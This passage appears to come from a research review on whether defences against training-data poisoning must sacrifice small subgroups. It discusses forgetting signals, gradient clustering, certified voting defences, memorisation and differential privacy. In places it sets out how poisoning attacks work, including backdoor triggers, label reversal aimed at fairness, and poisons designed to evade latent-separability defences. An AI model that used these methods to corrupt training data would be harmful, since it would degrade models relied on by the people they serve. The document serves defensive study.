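The guarantee doesn't protect a group from poisoned data placed inside it, because the bound grows with the amount of corruption in that group. It also covers only averages. If an attacker swapped the labels of equal numbers of high and low earners within a group, the group's average outcome would stay the same, so the guarantee could hold even if the model became wrong about most of the group.

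Very small groups also gain little from the method. Hu and colleagues divide the number of errors in a group by the size of the whole dataset, so a group that makes up 2% of the data can't have an error above 0.02, even if every prediction is wrong. They left Asian residents, about 2% of the sample, out of their later comparisons for this reason. With six groups and ε = 0.01, their theorem requires more than 100 million records, and the resulting bound of about 0.04 would still be meaningless for a group of that size because it is above the group's maximum possible error. The method worked with about 20,000 records in practice, but only the results for larger groups are informative.

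### When stopping the attack helps the group

Some attackers aim to harm a particular group, so stopping them directly helps that group. In the oracle runs with the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, keeping Just Train Twice from amplifying the poisoned examples stopped the attack and raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points.

Other attacks target fairness between groups. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) describes one that uses a substitute model to find members of the advantaged group whom the model would reject and members of the disadvantaged group whom it would accept. These predictions go against the pattern the attacker wants, so the attacker adds copies of these people's records with the labels reversed, retrains the substitute model and repeats the process.

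Across three small datasets and four types of model, the attack increased the gap between men and women in true- or false-positive rates by 16 to 83 percentage points. Chan and Tong call the attack stealthy, but they obtained these figures by adding one poisoned record for every clean one. Accuracy fell by more than 18 points in 11 of the 12 cases, which most developers would notice. They didn't test any defences, so the attack shows that the two goals can coincide but not that an existing defence achieves both.

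*Fairis* tests a defence against this kind of attacker. Three participants train a shared model, and one of them tries to make it unfair. Each participant reports how unfair its own model is, and the server gives less weight to those with worse scores. On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan records, this reduced the attacker's weight from 39.5% under ordinary averaging to 0.5%. The honest participants' gap in true-positive rates fell only from 0.390 to 0.364, a small change for three runs on so little data. On Adult, a larger set of census records, the honest participants saw no benefit, because their own models were so unfair that the attacker's didn't stand out. The scheme also assumes that the attacker reports its own unfairness honestly.

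A more convincing result comes from Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, though their attackers can only change labels. Ten participants train a shared image classifier on very different data, and two of them have poisoned labels. Fairness methods for this setting often give more weight to participants with high loss, which also helps the poisoned ones. FairMean limits the extra weight:

weight = 1 + κ × loss/(loss + τ)

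The weight rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + κ. A participant whose loss equals τ gets half the possible extra weight. The table shows the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy among honest participants. "Random flip" replaces labels with random wrong ones, and "pairwise flip" swaps classes in fixed pairs.

| Method | No attack (%) | Random flip (%) | Pairwise flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.6 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
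| q-FFL, a fairness method with no limit on the extra weight | 57.2 | 46.3 | 38.4 |
| q-FFL with a trimmed mean as defence | 57.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| FairMean | 55.9 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

Adding the trimmed mean to q-FFL severely worsened results for the worst-off honest participant. Zheng and colleagues argue that such filters may discard honest updates just for being unusual. FairMean keeps every update, and under attack it did better than plain averaging for both the worst-off participant and the average one. Some trade-off remains, because a higher κ gives more help to participants who are doing badly but also increases the maximum influence of poisoned ones.

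### The ratio of the attacker's share to the group's share

An attacker's power over a group depends largely on the ratio α/P₀. Blum and colleagues prove that corrupting a share α of the data can change a group's measured approval rate under a given classifier by at most

α / ((1 − α)P₀ + α)

The table gives this limit for α = 1%. The last column shows roughly how much of the group any learner must get wrong in one of the two possible situations, if nothing else in the data reveals the true labels. This follows from the earlier argument about copying with opposite labels.

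| Group share (P₀) | α/P₀ | Largest change in measured approval rate (points) | Unavoidable error within the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 50.3 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91.0 | 50 |

When the ratio is well below 0.1, even the copying attack can do little harm to the group, so a large loss of worst-group accuracy would suggest a fault in the method. Strict fairness requirements are an exception. The overall loss from requiring equal opportunity is largest when the ratio is around √α, which is 0.1 in this table.

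At ratios between about 0.1 and 1, an attacker can make part of the group's data useless. Konstantinov and Lampert's general guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires a ratio below about 1/21. How much a learner can protect the group depends on the attack and the definition of fairness. At a ratio of 1 or more, an attacker can contradict every record in the group, and a learner that has only the corrupted data can't guarantee the group anything better than chance.

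The main experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues were close to that limit. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ratio was about 0.85 for waterbirds on land and 1.1 for blond men in CelebA. An attacker using copies could have contradicted most or all of the images in those groups. The attackers in the experiments used other strategies, however, and the oracle runs still produced good models. In the subpopulation attack on CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy a lot at a ratio of 1.1, but hardly at all at 2.2.

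The ratio sets the limit for the worst attack, but the damage from a weaker one depends heavily on the training method. In the FairMean experiments, the ratio was about 2, since the two poisoned participants together held roughly twice as much data as a typical honest one. They flipped labels without targeting anyone's records. The lowest accuracy among honest participants fell by four or five points with FairMean, by 17 to 22 points with plain averaging, and by about 50 or more with q-FFL and the trimmed mean.

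## Can poisoned and rare samples be told apart from the training data alone?

A training method can both protect a small group and resist an attack only if it treats the group's samples and the poisons differently, so the two must differ in something the method can measure. Whether they do is the first factual question on which the three views disagree. People who think the goals are opposed expect an attacker to remove any such difference. People who blame the methods expect to find one that current methods don't measure. People who hold the third view think it depends on the attack. Most of the evidence comes from research on accidental errors, such as wrong labels, which nobody was trying to hide.

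### How quickly a model forgets

A sample that a model learns late may have a wrong label or belong to a rare group. Maini, Garg and colleagues looked for a signal that separates the two in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022). They split the training data at random into halves, trained a model on the first half until it got every sample right, and continued training on the second half only. A sample's forgetting time is the epoch in this second stage after which the model never gets it right again.

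Suppose a picture of a frog in the first half has the label "truck". The second half contains many correctly labelled frogs, and training on them soon changes the model's prediction back to "frog". A correctly labelled picture of something rare resembles few pictures in the second half, so training on that half changes its prediction little, and the model forgets it slowly. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model. With unlimited training the model forgets the rare samples too, so the difference is temporary. It also depends on the learning rate in the second stage, because the model forgets nothing if the rate is too low and almost everything if it is too high.

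To test the signal, they gave random wrong labels to 10% of the images in several datasets. The table shows how well each signal ranked the mislabelled images above the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
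| Total confidence in the label during the first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Forgetting time did much better than learning time. The paper states that forgetting time beat the alternatives on every dataset, but the paper's figures show total confidence slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. The combined ranking did best on all three datasets, which suggests that learning and forgetting times contain different information.

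To study rare samples, Maini and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with five subclasses of between 32 and 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, but forgetting time hardly did, so a filter that removed quickly forgotten images should spare small subclasses. However, they added no label errors to this test, and they combined mislabelled and rare samples only in artificial data.

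The small subclasses were also merely rare, whereas a waterbird on land is an exception to a pattern. The second half of the Waterbirds data would contain well over a thousand landbirds on land, and training on them could move the waterbird's prediction towards "landbird", just as training on the other frogs moves the mislabelled frog's prediction back towards "frog". The linear proof rules this out by assuming that different groups share no features.

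There is some evidence that rare samples can be mistaken for label errors in practice. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot earliest included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. They recommend inspecting such images to discover whether a model relies on backgrounds. However, a developer who deleted them as label errors would lose the images that a method for protecting under-represented groups needs.

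A backdoor might have the opposite effect. The 47 poisons in the Waterbirds experiments would be split about evenly between the two halves of the data, and those in the second half would keep training the model to associate a white square with "waterbird". The model might then forget the poisons more slowly than the genuine waterbirds on land. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Detecting a hard sample without knowing why it is hard

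Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 difficulty measures on a wider range of problems. They made some images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, hard in one of eight ways. They mislabelled some, either at random or with a class that people might confuse with the correct one. For others, they added noise, changed the texture or substituted an unrelated picture. They also made valid but atypical images by zooming in or shifting the subject partly out of the frame. They then checked whether each measure rated the altered images as harder than the normal ones, in more than 14,000 combinations of measure, problem, dataset and model.

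Random wrong labels and unrelated pictures were much easier to detect than plausible wrong labels and atypical images. The best general-purpose measures tracked the model's confidence during training. Measures of the same type usually did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the ranking of the types changed with the problem. For example, distance from the average representation of a class did very well at detecting plausible wrong labels.

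This partly supports Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' argument that switching to another difficulty measure won't help. Switching to a similar measure probably won't, but a different type of measure picks out different samples.

However, the benchmark tested whether measures could detect hard images, not whether they could identify what made them hard. Nearly every run contained only one kind of hard image, so a measure could score well on both wrong labels and atypical images without being able to tell them apart. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that these measures "cannot tell you which hardness type exists in a dataset". None of the eight problems they tested was deliberate poisoning. Their atypical images made up at least 5% of the data, about four times the share of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

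### Which samples survive data selection

The choice of measure can also determine which groups remain in the data. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied data selection, which means training on part of a dataset to save computing time. They scored the samples in ten datasets with five measures. Three come from training a model on the data: EL2N, the entropy of the predictions, and the number of times the model learned a sample and then forgot it. The other two measure how far a network's representation of a sample is from the centre of its class or of the nearest cluster.

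EL2N and entropy were much better than chance at picking out samples that break the main pattern on all five datasets in the main comparison. The distance measures were much better than chance only on the simpler datasets. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures where about 5% of the samples break the pattern, distance to the class centre had an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for chance. A filter based on that distance should remove rare and common samples at similar rates.

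The next table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of each dataset. "Distance" means distance to the nearest cluster centre, and CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Highest EL2N | Lowest EL2N | Greatest distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 | 37.1 |
| UrbanCars | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
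| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 78.9 |

On Waterbirds, keeping the hardest samples (those with the highest EL2N scores) helped the worst group, and keeping the easiest seriously harmed it. On CelebA, by contrast, training on the easiest images raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points over random selection, and training on the hardest lowered it by about as much. Some of the low figures in the study come from models whose average accuracy had also collapsed. Even so, the results show that discarding hard samples does not always hurt small groups.

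One reason may be that many of the hardest samples don't help the model learn anything useful. Dharmasiri and colleagues used group labels to build small training sets with equal numbers of samples from each group. Training on each group's hardest samples worked no better than training on random samples from each group, and often worked worse.

They also tried skipping the hardest 3% of samples and selecting the next hardest. This raised worst-group accuracy when they kept only 2% or 5% of Waterbirds, even though it left fewer exceptions to the pattern in the training set. The result is encouraging for methods that set an upper limit on difficulty, but 2% of Waterbirds is fewer than 100 images, and the study did not add any poisoned samples.

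### Attempts to serve both goals

DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, uses such a cut-off on loss. In their tests on CelebA, the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with training on the hardest samples, and 72.2% with DORO. On CivilComments, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%.

The cut-off leaves little room for error. Ignoring 0.5% of CelebA worked best, and worst-group accuracy eventually fell as more was ignored. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so ignoring 1% could remove the whole group.

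DORO also needed group labels to get these results. Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the settings and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without the labels. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, point out that without those labels DORO did no better than ordinary training.

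DORO does have a theoretical guarantee that covers deliberate poisoning, because it allows the corrupted share of the data to be anything at all. If the method ignores a share equal to the corruption rate α, and the smallest group's share is P₀, then:

worst-group loss ≤ max{ 3 × DORO's loss, (3σ/P₀) × √(α/(1 − α)) }

DORO's loss is the quantity the method minimises on the corrupted data. σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss over the clean population.

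With α and P₀ both at 1%, the second term is about 30σ, which is too large to be useful because a group of this size can't have an average loss above 10σ without pushing the whole population's root-mean-square loss above σ. For any group, this limit is σ/√P₀. The guarantee therefore adds information only when the group is more than about nine times as large as the attacker's share, which excludes the smallest groups in the poisoning experiments.

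Zeng and colleagues try to separate groups from outliers before giving any sample more weight. Their method, GraSP, trains an ordinary model and computes the gradient of each sample's loss. It then clusters the gradients within each class, using an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers. GraSP discards the outliers and passes the clusters to group DRO as if they were labelled groups.

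Logistic regression shows why gradients might work better than the representations that GEORGE clusters. For an input x with label 0 or 1, the gradient is

(predicted probability of class 1 − label) × (x, 1)

where the extra 1 corresponds to the model's constant term. If the model is right and confident, the first factor is close to zero, so the samples it handles well shrink into one tight cluster. Those it gets wrong stay spread out according to what they look like.

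GraSP's clusters matched the true groups much better than GEORGE's. On Waterbirds, GraSP scored 0.75 and GEORGE 0.28 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and random grouping scores about 0. Zeng and colleagues then flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. GEORGE's score fell to 0.26, while GraSP's stayed the same to four decimal places, which is surprising after changes to 5% of the data.

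The accuracy results are less convincing. On clean Waterbirds, GraSP's worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, below GEORGE's 75.2%. On the contaminated version, each method's reported worst-group and average accuracies are identical to its figures on CivilComments, so one set is probably a copying error. The best support comes from an artificial dataset of 1,000 points with 5% of the labels flipped, where GraSP reached 80%, compared with 60% for both GEORGE and DORO and 53% for ordinary training.

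GraSP and EPIc both discard samples with isolated gradients, but EPIc deleted many of the waterbirds on land, whereas GraSP grouped the birds fairly well. The methods use different clustering rules, and they also get their gradients differently. GraSP takes them from a simple classifier built on a fixed network, while EPIc takes them repeatedly from a network that is still training. Whether a method treats a rare image as isolated seems to depend on these choices as well as on the image.

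Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that objectives like DORO's could be counterproductive because they are so sensitive to extreme samples. For a different objective, they prove an error guarantee of order √α for linear models with suitable losses, against an attacker who can inspect the clean data and replace any share α of it. But this objective protects against limited shifts between the training and test populations, not against poor accuracy on one small group. The proof also assumes that removing any share of the clean data as small as the attacker's would barely change the data's averages, so a group of that size can't have much effect on them.

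### Scattered errors and concentrated ones

Wrong labels can badly damage group methods even if nobody chose them to do harm. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped a random share of the Waterbirds training labels and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Method | No flips (%) | 10% flipped (%) | 20% flipped (%) | 30% flipped (%) |
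|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |

KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours and then retrains the last layer of the network. It performed much better than the two methods that rely on loss.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) instead gives more weight to samples on which the model is uncertain. The model should be unsure about samples it can't classify by the misleading cue. It should still be fairly sure of the right answer for a common image with a random wrong label, so the method would not give that image extra weight. According to Jo and colleagues, this approach needs two full training runs and tends to be less accurate when the labels are clean. Like Zhao and Wressnegger's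 entropy-based backdoor defence, it is also likely to miss rare samples that the model gets confidently wrong.

Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the groups that break the main pattern. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. The groups contain about 240 images, so the highest rate means about 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set. Ten times as many wrong labels did far less damage when the flips were random across the whole dataset. On CelebA, where the researchers flipped labels only for blond men, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 63.7%, and the highest rate affected about 0.5% of the data.

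The likely reason is that the flipped labels match what the background predicts, so the model learns them easily. A waterbird on land with the label "landbird" is also likely to have neighbours with the same label. The waterbirds on land that still have correct labels now look like errors.

Ranking the samples by loss then gives the opposite order to the one in the theorem of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, which covers poisons made from the best-learned group. An upper cut-off on loss would remove genuine birds and keep the corrupted ones. Jo and colleagues' method still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds at the highest rate, but it compares the training data with clean, group-labelled validation images.

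Success against random label errors is weak evidence that a method will work against poisoning. Random errors are scattered, so each one contradicts many correct samples and has little in common with the other errors. The poisoned samples in a simple backdoor attack resemble one another, as do the members of a rare group.

Forgetting time and GraSP both distinguish scattered exceptions from shared ones. That is a sensible way to tell random errors from groups, but it could make a backdoor look like a group. With GraSP, poisons that share a trigger and a label could form a dense cluster, which group DRO would then amplify. GraSP might do better against Gradient Matching, because Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of its effective poisons were far apart.

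### Attackers who know the signal

An attacker who knows what a defence measures can design poisons to evade it. Some defences look for poisons as a separate cluster in a network's internal representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found that poisons from a diverse set of existing attacks did separate in this way, and then designed attacks to prevent this separation.

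The attacker adds the trigger to some correctly labelled images as well as to the usual mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled images weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so the network is less likely to represent every image with the trigger in the same distinctive way. The attacker also varies the trigger between training images and uses a stronger version at test time, which keeps the attack's success rate high. Defences that relied on poisoned and clean images forming separate clusters performed poorly against these attacks.

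The same trick would make the white squares in the Waterbirds experiments weaker evidence of poisoning. A developer who noticed the squares would find them on correctly labelled images too, and could no longer assume that every image with a square was poisoned. The correctly labelled images would look like a small, legitimate group with an unusual mark.

Tests on standard attacks can therefore make a signal look more reliable than it is, because a defence that separates existing poisons from rare samples may rely on a difference that the attacks' designers had no reason to remove.

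An attack can work without producing separate clusters, but it still has to meet some requirements. A backdoor must teach the model to follow the trigger even when the rest of the image indicates another class, and an attack that flips a group's labels needs enough wrong labels to outweigh the right ones. Signals tied to these requirements should be harder to remove, although *Narcissus* showed that small attacks could evade a defence based on how quickly a model learns the trigger.

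It is also harder to imitate a particular rare group than to avoid standing out. To defeat a defence that used several signals, the poisoned samples might have to match the group's loss, forgetting time, gradients and representations at once, and still change the model's behaviour. An attacker can get round this problem by copying the group's records and giving them the opposite labels, because the inputs are then identical. For backdoors that depend on wrong labels, nobody seems to have shown that an attacker can always match a rare group this closely, or that a defence can always prevent it.

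## Must a defence that distrusts any few contributors ignore small groups?

Some defences train the model so that no small set of samples can change a prediction, whatever the samples contain. These defences don't try to recognise poisoned samples, so an attacker gains nothing by imitating a rare group. But a rare group's samples are also a small set, so a defence that removes the influence of every small set might remove the group's influence too. Whether it must do so is the second factual question on which the three views disagree.

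### The counting argument

Let D be a training set without any samples from a certain group, and let G be the group's samples. Write A(D, x) for the prediction that a training method A gives on input x after training on D. Suppose that adding any m samples or fewer to D can't change the prediction on x. If the group has m samples or fewer, G is one of the sets this guarantee covers, so

A(D + G, x) = A(D, x)

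A model trained with the group's samples therefore makes the same prediction as one trained without them. The proof holds for any training method, whether or not the samples in G are genuine.

A developer usually has only the full dataset, D + G, so they can't check a guarantee about D. The argument still works if the guarantee for D + G covers removals as well as additions, because removing the whole group takes at most m changes.

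The result is about how much a small group can influence the model, and limiting that influence need not make predictions for the group less accurate. The group loses nothing if the rest of the data already leads to the right prediction for it, as pictures of waterbirds on water might for waterbirds on land. Groups can lose accuracy when their own samples are the only evidence about them, as with the patients in the earlier example who respond unusually to a drug. If a correct prediction for these patients depends on their records, no defence can guarantee that the prediction will stay correct when those records are removed.

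No useful defence can guarantee, for every possible training set, that changing up to m samples will leave a prediction unchanged. Anyone could turn one dataset into any other by changing m samples at a time, so if no step could alter the prediction, the model would predict the same thing whatever the data. Real guarantees therefore hold only for some inputs and some datasets.

On Waterbirds, an attacker with 1% of the training images controls about 47, and the training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land. A guarantee against 47 changes covers the removal of any 47 of those images, though not all 56, so the model must predict as if it had seen only nine of them, whichever nine they are. The guarantee has to be stronger if the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts an altered image as two changes, a removal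 and an addition. By that count, a defence against 47 altered images must withstand 94 changes, which covers the removal of all 56 images.

### Defences that take a vote

Levine and Feizi's method is the standard example of a defence with a proven guarantee of this kind. It assigns each training sample to one of many separate parts, using a number that a fixed rule computes from the sample. The developer trains one classifier on each part, and the final prediction is the class that gets the most votes. Adding or removing a sample affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

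In the worst case, that change takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

number of changes ≤ (votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small correction for ties. If 100 classifiers split 80 to 20, the prediction survives any 29 changes, or 30 if the rule for breaking ties favours the leading class. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

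The guarantee can cover at most half as many changes as there are parts, so withstanding more changes requires more parts with fewer samples in each. The table shows how this would affect Waterbirds if the rule spread the images evenly and at random.

| Number of parts | Images in each part | Most changes a prediction could survive | Parts with no waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 | 5 | 0 |
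| 50 | 96 | 25 | 16 |
| 94 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| 200 | 24 | 100 | 151 |

With 94 parts, a prediction could survive 47 changes only if the vote were unanimous, and more than half the classifiers would have been trained without a single waterbird on land. With 200 parts, the 56 birds can be in the training data of at most 56 classifiers, so they can decide the result only when the other votes are fairly close.

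In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the method lowered even average accuracy. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, accuracy was 70.2%, and correct predictions on half the test images were guaranteed to withstand nine changes to the training set. Nine images are about 0.02% of that set, far less than the 1% that attackers control in many experiments. Splitting the data into 250 parts reduced accuracy to 55.7% and the median guarantee to five changes, because the individual classifiers became so weak that their votes scattered. The method did much better on handwritten digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 parts, accuracy was 93.4%, and correct predictions on half the test images were guaranteed to withstand 509 changes. Levine and Feizi didn't measure accuracy on rare groups.

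Later work has improved the guarantees. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version that uses each sample to train several classifiers.

Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, every classifier can learn visual features from the whole training set without its labels, then use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the general version, and half the test images were safe against 392 flipped labels.

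The counting argument still applies to the labels. If 392 flips can't change a prediction, neither can flipping every label in a group of 392 or fewer. But the group's images still help to shape the features, and the model can learn the right label from other examples. If it represents a waterbird on land much like a waterbird on water, it can learn from the thousand or so labelled waterbirds on water. Nobody seems to have tested this on Waterbirds, but it shows how a defence could limit the influence of every small set of labels and still classify a small group well.

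### Learning from fewer examples

The number of poisoned samples a model can withstand may depend on how much data the task requires. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, then no defence with N training samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that once an attacker controls N/n samples, a random draw of n will contain about one of them. They prove this limit for several simple problems, including one where each input's label is unrelated to the others and the learner can only memorise, but leave the general claim as a conjecture.

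They state the conjecture separately for each test input, since some inputs need more data than others. It therefore has a direct consequence for rare groups. Suppose that a correct prediction for a member of the group requires s samples from that group. A dataset must have about s/P₀ samples to include that many, so the number of tolerable poisons is about

N / (s/P₀) = N × P₀ / s

which is the number of samples the group has, divided by the number it needs. If a learner needs ten waterbirds on land, it could tolerate roughly 56/10, or about six, poisons when predicting for that group. If it needs only two, the figure is 28. These numbers are rough because the conjecture leaves the constant open, but they suggest a much tighter limit than the counting argument, which rules out only guarantees against 56 changes or more.

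The formula also shows how both goals could improve together, since a learner that needs fewer examples of a rare group can serve smaller groups and withstand more poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding altered copies of the training images, a common way to learn more from limited data. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of changes that voting defences could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the GTSRB traffic signs. They didn't report results for rare groups, so it is unclear whether images from those groups benefited as much as the average image.

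### Why rare cases need memorisation

The counting argument is closely related to an older question about why neural networks memorise their training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a method memorises a sample's label as

memorisation = P(correct on the sample, if it is in the training set) − P(correct on the sample, if it is left out)

If no single sample can change a prediction, this difference is zero for every sample. More generally, Feldman points out that this kind of stability, which is useful against poisoning, limits how much a method can memorise. If changing one sample never shifts the probabilities of a prediction by more than γ, no label can have a memorisation score above γ.

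That limit reduces accuracy when the data contain many rare subpopulations. Suppose a training set of n samples contains only one picture of a certain kind. Such pictures might make up about one in n of the population, which makes the label worth learning, or they might be so rare that the model will never be given another. One picture isn't enough to tell which, so an accurate learner has to memorise both sorts.

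Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% with ten classes.

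In another of Feldman's examples, the data come from two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each. The larger group supplies 50,000 samples and the smaller 10,000. The table compares the best possible learner's error with the extra error from capping memorisation at one half.

| Group | Best possible error (%) | Added by the cap (points, at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, 50,000 samples | 1.8 | 1.5 |
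| Smaller, 10,000 samples | 11.3 | 3.5 |

The cap harms the smaller group more than twice as much as the larger one. But the gap between the groups was already 9.5 points, and the cap adds only about two. Most of the smaller group's disadvantage comes from having less data and would exist without any defence or attacker.

Than identifies other disadvantages that small groups can face without an attacker. If even the best classifier makes mistakes on a group, equal error rates require raising the overall rate to at least that group's unavoidable one. For example, if 10% of a group's cases are unpredictable and everyone else's are easy, everybody's error rate would have to be at least 10%. Than also proves that a type of model too simple to capture a group's pattern will fail that group however much clean data it gets. To find out how much a defence harms a small group, researchers therefore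 need to compare the defended model with an undefended model of the same type trained on clean data, rather than just measure the gap between groups in the defended model.

Feldman's results apply most strongly when the label of one subpopulation can't be predicted from the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how well this kind of theory applies to more typical datasets. Where it does apply, a defender can't choose which samples to keep by measuring memorisation, because models memorise useless or mislabelled rare samples as well as useful ones, as *SoK* (2023), another survey, points out. Capping memorisation would weaken what the model learns from both kinds. It may also harm performance beyond the rare cases themselves, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*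 (2025) suggests that memorised examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Private learning as a comparison

Differential privacy is the best-studied way of limiting what one person's data can do to a model. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set Z of possible models,

P(A(S) is in Z) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in Z) + δ

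Small values of ε and δ mean that nobody can learn much about one record from the finished model. They also limit an attacker's influence on the model. If δ is zero, m poisoned records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(mε).

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) proved in *How unfair is private learning?* that this protection harms rare subpopulations when their labels are independent of everyone else's. If δ is zero and a subpopulation has fewer than about ln 2/ε samples, a private method misclassifies it with a probability above a fixed minimum, which is one in six when there are two equally likely labels.

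The same number also limits the protection against poisoning. An attacker with m poisons can multiply the probability of a successful attack by at most e^(mε), which is no more than 2 when m is at most ln 2/ε. So the groups that Sanyal and colleagues prove will suffer are about the same size as the attacks that can at most double this probability. This is a softer version of the counting argument, because the method doesn't have to ignore the group completely but can't rely on it much.

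Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple private method. It flips each training label with probability 47.5%, then gives every subpopulation the majority label among its own samples. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. A subpopulation with three samples gets the wrong label about 46% of the time, which is little better than guessing. For a subpopulation with more than 6,000 samples, the error rate is below 5%, because the random flips largely cancel out.

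Overall accuracy can hide the harm. They show that, for ε below 1.11, a private method can have an overall error rate of 2.5% or less while its error rate on rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. Their proof assumes that the method makes no mistakes on subpopulations with more than one sample. They also show that extremely strict privacy can narrow the gap, but only because the model starts to fail on common subpopulations too.

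These results are less alarming for groups such as the waterbirds on land. For the proof to cover a group of 56, ε would have to be about 0.012, with δ at zero. If δ is 0.00001, the proof doesn't cover groups of ten or more at any value of ε. But a looser setting gives little protection against poisoning. With ε = 1, the formula allows 47 poisoned examples to multiply an attack's probability of success by up to e^47, which is too large to be a useful limit.

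Group size is also only part of the explanation. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA into small subpopulations using 11 attributes, and found that stricter privacy widened the accuracy gap between them and the whole dataset. When they used a different set of 11 attributes, the subpopulations were similar in size to the first ones, but the gap didn't widen. A likely reason is that some small subpopulations resemble common ones closely enough for the model to classify them without relying on their own samples.

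### Attacks on the group itself

So far, defences have harmed the small group by reducing its influence on the model. A model without such a defence can learn more from the group, but an attacker can exploit that. Jagielski and colleagues proved that this vulnerability is unavoidable for "locally dependent" learners, which decide each subpopulation's label using only its own samples. If n training samples come from k subpopulations, at least one has n/k samples or fewer. An attacker who adds that many samples with the opposite label can prevent the learner from reliably keeping its original decision. With 50,000 samples and 100 subpopulations, 500 poisoned samples, or 1% of the data, are enough.

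Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why this may overstate the danger. Real models don't classify every subpopulation independently of the others, and the theorem covers only automatic defences, not those that use a carefully checked validation set. Their experiments support the first point. Even with two poisoned samples for every genuine one, no subpopulation's accuracy fell to zero. On the Adult census records, for example, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

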